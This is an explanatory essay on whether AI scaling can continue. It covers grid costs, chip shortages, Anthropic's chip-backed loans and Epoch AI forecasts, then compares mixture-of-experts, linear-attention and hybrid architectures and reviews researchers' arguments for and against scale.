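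The evidence on household bills is mixed. PJM is the largest American electricity market. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated that data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one auction to secure enough power stations for 2025–26. Customers across the region pay for that through their bills. Because the auction buys capacity for expected demand, households were partly paying for data centres that didn't exist yet. But a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, average electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so more customers can share it.

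These findings are compatible because a new data centre helps pay for the power lines where there is spare capacity, but raises the price for everyone where supply is already tight. When supply is tight, how much other customers pay depends largely on whether the regulator makes the data centre pay for the new plants and lines it needs. The states that saw price relief up to 2024 may not see it again, because much larger sites have opened since then.

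Residents also object to noise, water use and the loss of farmland. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that opposition had helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of these were only delayed. The total is less than half of what the hyperscalers invested in the first quarter of 2026, so by that count local opposition had affected where and when companies built more than how much they built.

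### Chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the supply of chips has grown, which they can't do indefinitely. At the end of 2025 they used about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute. Epoch AI uses a starting share of 20% to illustrate the limit. If the two companies quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. If the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the supply of new chips is growing, they would need all of it by mid-2029.

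Rental prices suggest that computing power is already in short supply. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's older Colossus 1 site, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Even if the deal covers 600,000 H100 equivalents, twice what Colossus 1 holds, Anthropic could be paying $2.85 an hour for each, well above the usual $2.

The supply of computing power can still rise quickly. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100 equivalents in its third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in its second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The world's capacity to run AI agents also grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, because newer chips are better suited to running agents than their peak speed implies. Memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early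 2024.

### Power

The United States has so far managed to power its large data centres, but the next ones have to be built where a grid connection is available. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* mentions Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and fewer rules. A site also needs permits and a builder who has already ordered the equipment. Anthropic's 1.43 GW of new buildings are spread over five sites, so several developers can work at once and use grid connections they already have.

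Electricity is only about 7% of a data centre's yearly cost, so a company can afford to run its own generators if grid power would take too long to arrive. Power therefore delays growth more than it limits it, at least while AI needs only a small part of a large country's supply.

### Borrowed money

Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres in November 2025. It didn't have the cash, so most of the money came from lenders. A separate company borrows from investors, buys the TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the chips, and Broadcom covers part of any remaining loss. A similar arrangement pays for the buildings, with Google backing the rent.

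Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the $34.5 billion in debt. Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5% on the unguaranteed $4.5 billion. The gap slightly overstates the value of the guarantee, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Some investors were still willing to lend without the guarantee, at a rate that suggests they saw the risk as real but tolerable.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, but an article in The Information calls capital, rather than compute, the primary bottleneck. The article introduces a panel of executives from three companies that rent out chips. These companies have to raise a lot of money to buy the chips, so a shortage of capital affects them first. The hyperscalers used to pay for most of their building from profits, but in June 2026 Epoch AI expected their capital spending to exceed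 their operating cash flow within months.

Anthropic's loans show that a fast-growing developer can borrow a lot in a good year, but they are weaker evidence of what it could borrow in a bad one. The guarantee on the loans works best if only Anthropic gets into trouble. Its guarantors, Broadcom and Google, both profit from selling and deploying TPUs, so a fall in demand for AI across the industry would reduce Anthropic's income, the resale value of the chips and the guarantors' own sales at the same time.

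### The 2024 forecast for 2030, so far

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, and that power and chips were the tightest limits. A run of that size would take 64 million H100s and 90 GW for 90 days, so the forecast depended on more efficient chips and longer runs. Epoch AI expected single sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030.

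The first gigawatt site was running in 2026 and Microsoft plans to pass 2 GW in 2028, which puts construction ahead of that forecast. Training runs are behind it. On the older trend, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026, roughly ten times the high estimate for GPT-4.5. Developers had enough chips for this but used them to run experiments, do reinforcement learning and serve customers. If Anthropic's next run uses 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2027, the largest runs would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP four years later. That is slower than the older trend, so the forecast could still come true.

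Whether anyone will pay for continued growth is more doubtful. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still argues that growth can continue to the end of the decade, and names investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most credible reasons for a change of pace. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* is more cautious. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, sustaining fourfold annual growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. Spending would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

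A slowdown in data centre growth before 2030 looks more likely than not, unless AI earns far more than it does now. It would probably begin around 2028 or 2029, when the leading developers can no longer expand by taking over chips from others.

### What a slowdown would do

A slowdown in spending wouldn't stop growth in compute straight away, because old chips keep working. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the computing power in use at the end of that year came from new chips. If spending had then stayed flat, chips had improved by 30% a year and none had been retired, the stock would still have grown by 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third.

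*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, estimates how much slower growth in compute would delay gains in capability. It uses METR's time horizon, a measure of capability based on task length. Both the time horizon and training compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. If progress in algorithms also depends on investment in compute, the growth rate of the time horizon should be proportional to the growth rate of compute. For example, if the horizon doubles every seven months when compute grows fourfold a year, it should double every 14 months when compute grows only twofold a year.

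The three researchers applied this to OpenAI's projections of its compute, in which growth slows towards the end of the decade. They estimated that the first model able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability would arrive about seven years later than if the old trend continued.

That is a long delay to derive from a simple proportion, and the assumption of a steady rate has held up poorly. Since late 2024, the time horizon has grown faster, while the compute in the largest training runs has, if anything, grown more slowly. The model can partly account for this, since developers' total compute, including compute for experiments, was still growing quickly. It is less able to account for AI that speeds up research, because it assumes that progress can't feed on itself without more compute. If METR is right that AI is already making Anthropic's research faster, the delay would be shorter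 than seven years. There would still be some delay, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on and to test their ideas.

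## What have more efficient architectures achieved so far?

If chips and money become scarcer, developers will have to get more capability from each operation. One way is to change the architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside the model. Nearly every leading language model is still a transformer, but developers have changed its parts a great deal since 2017, mostly to reduce the computation each token needs.

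### Where a transformer spends its compute

A transformer is a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token use information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own.

Attention works rather like a search. For every token, the layer calculates a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values:

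O_t = Σ softmax(q_t · k_s / √d_h) v_s

Here q_t is the query of token t, k_s and v_s are the key and value of token s, and the sum runs over all tokens up to t. The softmax function produces the weights, and d_h is the length of each list. In "Maria left early because she was tired", the token "she" can put most of its weight on "Maria" and so take in information about her.

A text of T tokens contains about T²/2 pairs to compare, so doubling the length quadruples the work. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs, and a text of a million tokens has about 500 billion.

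Comparing tokens with one another adds little computation when texts are short. In the standard design, a layer has about 12d² parameters, a third of them in the attention part, where d is the layer's width (12,288 in GPT-3). At two operations per parameter, that is 24d² FLOP per token. Comparing the token with one earlier token and reading its value takes about another 4d FLOP. The comparisons therefore take as much computation as everything else once a token has 6d tokens before it, which is about 74,000 in GPT-3. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens, so comparisons added less than 3%, and the formula C ≈ 6ND could leave them out. At a million tokens, a model of the same width would use nearly 14 times as much computation for comparisons as for its parameters.

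Long texts also use a lot of memory, because as it writes, a model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache. Reasoning models and agents that work for hours produce very long texts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company's latest models, treats the quadratic growth in attention's computation as a basic limit on how far models can extend their reasoning.

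### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts saves computation in the feed-forward part, which holds most of the parameters. It replaces one large network with many small ones, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V3, a typical layer has 256 experts to choose from. The layer scores how well each expert suits the token, and the eight highest-scoring experts process it, along with a shared expert that handles every token. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

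Without correction, a mixture-of-experts model can send most tokens to a few experts, and the others learn little. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a simple remedy that adds a small bias to each expert's score when choosing the top eight. After every training step, DeepSeek lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model of the same size would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same text, 18 times as much.

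The dense model would perform better, so DeepSeek-V3 is less than 18 times as efficient. The dense model would apply all its parameters to every token and adjust all of them after every prediction. In DeepSeek-V3, the average expert handles one token in 32, so it learns directly from only about 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion training tokens. A fair comparison would use the compute a dense model needs to perform as well as DeepSeek-V3.

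*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Ant Group, compares a mixture of experts with a dense model trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts had 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token, and the dense model had 6.1 billion. The mixture of experts reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. That saving was about a third of its ratio of total to active parameters, which was 21. The paper also cites an earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, that performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. Its ratio was 5.7 and the saving was about 2.5-fold.

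The saving equals the ratio raised to the power 0.65 in the first of these results and 0.53 in the second. DeepSeek-V3 has a ratio of 18, so its saving would be roughly 5- to 7-fold. It could be larger, because Tian and colleagues found that the saving grows with the training budget.

The design also has drawbacks. All 671 billion parameters must sit in memory, even though each token uses few of them. At one byte per parameter, that takes nine chips with 80 gigabytes each, so the saving in computation helps a large company more than someone with a single machine. A mixture of experts also needs more text to make the best use of its training compute. The formulas that Tian and colleagues fitted imply that, at 10²² FLOP, it should train on about 1.8 times as many tokens as a dense model, which makes a shortage of good text slightly worse.

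Despite these drawbacks, the largest open-weight models all use the mixture-of-experts design, and they have become sparser. The Chinese company Moonshot AI found that adding experts consistently lowered the loss at a fixed compute budget, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on one of its models. A later Moonshot model, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), has 896 experts to choose from.

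| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.576 million, and the figure became famous in early 2025 as a sign that frontier models might be cheap. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining accounted for $5.33 million, teaching the model to handle longer texts for $0.24 million, and post-training for $0.01 million.

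According to the company's report, the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It covers chip rental, so it also leaves out salaries and the cost of data. Nor does it include the cost of developing one of the company's R1 reasoning models, from which DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs used about 10% to 23% of R&D compute. If DeepSeek's spending followed a similar pattern, the computing behind the model cost roughly $25 million to $58 million.

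However, $5.6 million is a believable cost for one training run. Doing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.664 million chip-hours takes 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each chip, which is an ordinary speed. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard scaling formulas to DeepSeek's model, predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, and concluded that the design follows the known scaling laws.

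DeepSeek-V3 is usually compared with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. Llama's final training run took 30.84 million chip-hours, according to *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. That is 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's, on somewhat better chips. DeepSeek reported better benchmark results for V3 than for any other open-weight model. This is a real gain in efficiency, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture-of-experts design, because DeepSeek-V3 also came out five months later, learned from different data and used less precise numbers, which chips process faster.

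### Three ways to make attention cheaper

The simplest way to make attention more efficient is a sliding window, in which each token attends only to the last few hundred or few thousand tokens. Computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text, but a layer can't directly access tokens from before the window.

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a running summary. Each layer keeps a table of numbers S of fixed size and updates it at every token. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, give a basic version:

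S_t = γ S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ and O_t = S_t q_t

The product v_t k_tᵀ writes the token's value into the table under its key. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gradually shrinks older entries. Multiplying the table by a query retrieves what the layer stored under similar keys. Processing the millionth token takes no more computation than processing the tenth.

State-space models such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, are derived from different mathematics but use nearly the same formula. In Mamba-2, γ depends on the token, so the model can learn to keep some information longer. Gated DeltaNet, a more recent design, also erases the old entry under a key before it writes a new one. Like LSTMs, all of these models carry a summary forward, but they can process many tokens at once during training, which LSTMs could not.

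In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that, for a text of 32,000 tokens, an ordinary attention layer in a model with 7 billion parameters needs a memory cache of 512 mebibytes, while a Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 mebibyte.

Sparse attention keeps all the earlier tokens available but reads only the most relevant ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, has 41 layers that can attend to distant tokens. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 of them use a lightweight indexer to score earlier positions and read only the 512 with the highest scores. The other 20 layers read a cache that merges every 128 tokens into one entry, so a million tokens become about 7,800 entries. The indexer still scans the earlier text for every new token, so part of the computation grows with the square of the text's length, but each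 comparison requires much less work.

With a context of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27% as much computation per token as DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 and 10% as much cache, although it uses more parameters for each token. These figures are for running the models, which differ in far more than attention. DeepSeek came closer to a matched test in 2025 with V3.2-Exp, when it added sparse attention to an existing model, kept the rest of the training similar and reported nearly the same benchmark scores.

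Reducing the compute that attention uses to compare tokens saves much less in pretraining, because developers do most of it on short texts. If these comparisons had required no compute, GPT-3's training compute would have fallen by less than 3%. To save much more than that, a new kind of attention has to help the model learn more from each token.

### What a running summary forgets

A table of fixed size can store only a limited number of details. If each key consists of 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be completely separate, and any further entries overlap with old ones and blur them. Such a summary can preserve the topic of a long contract but lose an account number from page three.

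In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Moonshot (2025) tested whether very small models could repeat a string of random tokens in reverse order and recall which value had followed a given key. Mamba-2 failed both tasks in their set-up, while newer linear designs with an erasing step did much better on texts of up to 2,048 tokens.

Better update rules therefore help but don't remove the limit. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that linear layers are good at knowledge and at skills that need only very short stretches of text, but that recalling something from more than a few hundred tokens back requires attention. According to the paper, linear layers learn such recall so slowly that even much longer training is unlikely to let them replace more than a sliding window of a few thousand tokens.

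Models built only from these layers have also stayed fairly small. Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size, but *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that Mamba and similar models had all stayed under 15 billion parameters. *Mamba-3* (2026) improves on earlier linear models, both alone and combined with attention layers, but it doesn't show that a large model can use linear layers without attention.

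### Hybrids

Most developers who use linear layers therefore mix them with full-attention layers. Zhang and colleagues' model, Kimi Linear, repeats three linear layers and one full-attention layer. It has 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. The team compared it with a full-attention model of the same size, trained the same way on the same 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Kimi Linear |
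|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| RULER, texts of 128,000 tokens | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 54.5 |

The cache shrinks by up to 75%, because three in four layers no longer need one. At a million tokens, the hybrid can generate text up to six times as fast as the full-attention model, but at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens the two process text at about the same speed.

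Zhang and colleagues compared mixtures of linear and full attention layers in smaller models trained with equal compute. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, was 5.77 with full attention alone, 5.65 with three linear layers for each full attention layer, 5.70 with seven and 5.82 with fifteen. The best mixture therefore lowered the loss by only about 0.02 compared with full attention.

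Merrill and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, found a larger gain. Their baseline was Olmo 3 7B, an open model in which three-quarters of the layers use a sliding window. To make Olmo Hybrid, they replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, kept the size and most settings nearly the same, and trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid reached the baseline's loss with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. Both models used about the same compute per token, so these are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5-fold and 2-fold.

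After pretraining, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 on mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower on code (17.1 against 19.6). It led in both after a further stage of training on selected data, but the two models used different data and settings in that stage, so the pretraining scores are the cleaner comparison.

Olmo Hybrid also did better than Olmo 3 on long texts, which seems surprising because many of its layers can lose details from earlier in the text. On RULER, a set of recall tasks, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens against 70.9 for Olmo 3 when the team extended both models to long texts in the same way. With a different extension method, it reached 85.0. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher, with 95.8 against about 92 or 93.

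Qiao and colleagues offer a likely explanation. They trained small hybrids with six different kinds of efficient layer, then limited how many earlier tokens each type of layer could use. Limiting the efficient layers to about 2,000 tokens hardly affected performance on long documents, but limiting the full-attention layers made it much worse. The full-attention layers handled long-range recall, and the efficient layers mainly influenced how quickly they learned it. Hybrids with a window of 2,048 tokens learned it more slowly than those with a window of 128, apparently because the larger window already supplied most of what the model needed to predict the next token. Olmo 3 has a window of 4,096 tokens, so part of the hybrid's advantage over it may come from Olmo 3 being slow to learn long-range recall.

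Theory also suggests that a few full-attention layers do something that other kinds of layer can't easily replicate. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that, on a task that chains several lookups together, even exponentially more linear layers add very little. It also proves that a single layer of sparse attention is weaker than one of full attention at finding two numbers with a given sum. Merrill and colleagues prove that linear layers contribute too, since a hybrid can solve some problems related to running computer code that neither kind of layer can solve alone.

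By 2026 hybrids were common among leading open-weight models. Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 all keep full attention in a minority of layers, though some fill the rest with sliding windows. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the most common share of full-attention layers at about one in four. Kimi K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 with full attention. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that it replaces those 24 layers with sparse attention, which reads up to 2,048 earlier positions at a time. The sparse layers can select any earlier token, but no layer in the model now reads the whole text at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their best models.

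### Small recursive models

A more radical idea is to run a tiny network many times. In 2025 the company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters and alternates between a fast module and a slow one as it improves its answer. Later that year Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters. TRM's two-layer network updates a set of working notes several times, revises its current answer, and then repeats the cycle. It can run those two layers more than 300 times on a single puzzle, so it uses far more computation than its size suggests.

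The developers tested both models on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. HRM scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and TRM scored about 45% and 8%. DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored about 16% and 1%. But larger reasoning models could already do much better. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, at a very high cost per puzzle.

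ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the benchmark, then tested HRM on unpublished puzzles, and the scores fell to 32% and 2%. When ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, performance dropped by only a few points. Most of HRM's success came from repeatedly refining its answers and from how it used its training examples, neither of which depends on the new architecture.

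Neither model could replace a language model. Both learn from the example pairs of the same puzzles they have to solve, in hundreds of recoloured and rotated versions. Each puzzle gets its own learned label, so the models can't attempt a new puzzle without more training. They produce a small grid of colours and can't read a question or write a sentence. A puzzle contains nearly everything needed to solve it, while a question about medicine or law depends on many facts that the model has to store, and TRM takes up only 14 megabytes at two bytes per parameter.

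These models show that repeated computation can replace parameters on problems with compact rules. Neither model's results on grids, mazes and sudoku show whether this also works for language.

### A constant saving or a steeper curve?

A design that halves the cost of training is worth having, but a competitor with twice the budget can match it. A new design changes how much scale matters only if its saving grows with the budget, which means its loss must fall more steeply with compute than a good transformer's. To test this, developers would have to train both on the same data with the same compute, tune the settings of both, repeat this at several sizes, and fit a curve of loss against compute to each.

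Over a wide range of compute budgets, a saving that grows with compute is worth far more than a constant one. If a design gives a 2-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP and the saving is constant, it is still 2-fold at 10²⁶. If the saving instead grows by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did in small experiments, it reaches about 380-fold.

Of the later designs, mixtures of experts have come closest to passing this test. Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters, tuning the settings separately for mixtures and dense models. Most of their comparisons used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the mixtures' compute saving grew throughout that range. For a model about as sparse as their 17.5-billion-parameter one, the fitted formula implies that the saving grows by about a quarter for every tenfold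 increase in compute, much more slowly than the transformer's advantage grew. If the trend continued, their 7-fold saving would become roughly 14-fold at DeepSeek-V3's compute budget.

That is a long extrapolation, and the saving can't keep growing indefinitely for a model with a fixed number of experts. DeepSeek-V3 uses one-eighteenth of its parameters for each token. A saving of more than 18-fold would mean it beat a dense model with the same total number of parameters and the same training text, which is hard to believe. Developers can add more experts, but Tian and colleagues found that the benefit of extra sparsity shrinks. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives from theory when extra experts mainly give a constant improvement and don't change the slope.

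Hybrids have done well in comparisons at equal data and compute, but the evidence is mixed on whether they improve faster than transformers as they scale. Zhang and colleagues compared hybrids with full-attention models at five sizes, from 0.65 to 1.7 billion active parameters, and found the hybrids more efficient even though the settings had been tuned only for full attention. Merrill and colleagues ran a separate series of controlled experiments and concluded that hybrids scale more efficiently than transformers. But Qiao and colleagues found that the loss curves of all six hybrids they tested closely overlapped with that of full attention. They fitted the curves to models with 15 to 65 million parameters and checked them on models with 104 and 477 million.

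There was no visible saving below half a billion parameters and a 1.5-fold saving at 7 billion. A steeper curve would produce this pattern, but so could the differences between the studies. Qiao and colleagues alternated one more efficient layer with one attention layer and used full attention throughout their baseline, while Merrill and colleagues used three linear layers for each attention layer and compared the linear layers with sliding windows. Settling the question would take one series of matched runs from under a billion parameters to well beyond 7 billion.

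Moonshot reports that Kimi K3, one of the newest large models, turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. The gain reflects both architectural changes (linear attention, new connections between layers and sparser experts) and better training methods and data, so the share due to architecture is unknown. Moonshot also more than tripled the number of active parameters.

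## Would a better method reduce the need for scale?

Moonshot made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, and also made it much larger. A company can use an efficiency gain either to spend less or to build a stronger model for the same money. The leading developers have mostly built stronger models. Several well-known researchers expect scale to matter less in future, either because they think extra compute will improve models too little or because they think language models are the wrong thing to scale.

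### The case for new methods

Sara Hooker, who used to run the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute has become an unreliable guide to performance. She points to small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On one public leaderboard, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model. Hooker credits better data and training techniques. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she repeats the argument and examples, and says she expects future progress to come from longer reasoning, synthetic data and better interfaces between people and AI.

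The number of parameters is only half of what determines training compute, though. The other half is the amount of text, and the small models had read far more of it. The formula 6ND gives these totals:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
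| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Llama 3 8B used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, so a smaller model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. The comparison with Falcon is better evidence for Hooker, because Llama 3 8B beat it with about a fifth of the compute. But Meta's 70-billion-parameter version did better still. Two of the directions Hooker recommends, longer reasoning and synthetic data, also use a lot of compute outside the main training run. She concedes that size is "the most de-risked tool we have to unlock new gains".

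Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, pairs Hooker's essay with an argument from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that anyone could see the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-4, but seeing the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took careful measurement. This is weak evidence about scale because, as Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's loss record, the company's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 came mostly from post-training. GPT-4.5, a fairer test, improved on GPT-4o, but by less than reasoning training did.

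Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, expects progress to depend on research again. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He says companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment, whereas a research project might produce nothing. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He describes the next period as a return to research, "just with big computers".

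Sutskever thinks the basic problem is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does well after 100. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Models resemble the first, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find. This might explain why a model can do very well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and later bring back the first.

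One remedy Sutskever discusses is a value function, which estimates during a task how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, while a simple reinforcement learning method gets no feedback until the game ends. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks developers could get the same results more slowly without them. Wei and colleagues' comparison of GRPO and PPO fits this view. PPO's extra network is a value function, and it was worth training only when compute was scarce.

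Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to found the company AMI Labs, thinks text is the wrong material to learn from. He wants "world models" that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next, including the results of their own actions. They would predict a summary of the next scene rather than every pixel, because details such as the movement of leaves are unpredictable and rarely matter for planning. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which takes this approach, learned from more than a million hours of video. It could then plan simple movements of a robot arm after training on only about 62 hours of robot recordings. Because V-JEPA 2 still learned from so much video, it supports the case against language models more than the case against scale.

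Sutton also criticises language models, although many of their developers cite "The Bitter Lesson" in support. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he objected that the models imitate what people say and have no goals of their own in the world. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another case of general learning beating built-in human knowledge. Reinforcement learning on checked answers meets part of this objection, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts, but only during training and only on tasks that a developer has set.

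### The case for scale

Pachocki attributes most of the intelligence of modern AI to training a better predictor on a very large body of data. A larger training run is one way to get a better predictor, but better data or a new method would work as well, so his view doesn't depend on ever larger runs. His safety proposal is consistent with this, because he wants developers to agree on limits to pretraining loss, which a company could reach with a new method and no extra compute.

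According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, he also recognises that loss does not measure advances made outside pretraining and that nobody knows how low it can go. In Lorica's summary, Anthropic similarly replied that a limit on loss would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to look for better ways to train.

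Dario Amodei has argued since about 2017 that a few basic ingredients, above all compute and data, matter much more than clever techniques. He also wrote, in a 2025 essay quoted in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, that every frontier company regularly finds methods that use compute more efficiently. He put the gain at about 1.2-fold for many of these methods, about 2-fold for some, and about 10-fold for a very few. But he argued that these gains lead companies "to spend more, not less, on training models", because a more intelligent system is so valuable.

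The clearest change of view in 2026 was Kaplan's. His 2020 paper did much to start the race for larger models, but by December he gave better algorithms most of the credit. Amodei delayed a large pretraining run in November to work on security and alignment, so the delay is not evidence against the returns from scale.

### What the comparison with people leaves out

People are the best evidence that much more efficient learning is possible. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest for models trained on that little text. DeepSeek V4-Pro learned from about 26 trillion words (at 0.8 words per token), over 250,000 times as many.

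But the model learned more than a child does, and can write in many languages and answer questions about law, chemistry and computer code. Sutskever accepts that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model, but thinks teenagers understand what they know more deeply and wouldn't make some of the model's mistakes.

Children also learn from more than words. LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data, some 50 times the amount of text then used to train a large language model. Much of that data is repetitive, because what a child sees changes little from one second to the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak well, so the amount of visual data can't fully explain how children learn language. How children use their senses may matter more,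 because they can drop a cup and see what happens, or ask a question when they're confused.

Evolution may also have given humans a head start. Sutskever describes a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions act as a value function that evolution built in.

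But evolution can't have built in much knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or less than 800 megabytes, while GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The genome has room for a way of learning and some basic drives, but hardly for a large store of facts. Sutskever's hope is therefore still plausible, because the genome's small size suggests that a compact and very efficient learning method exists, though evolution needed a very long search to find one.

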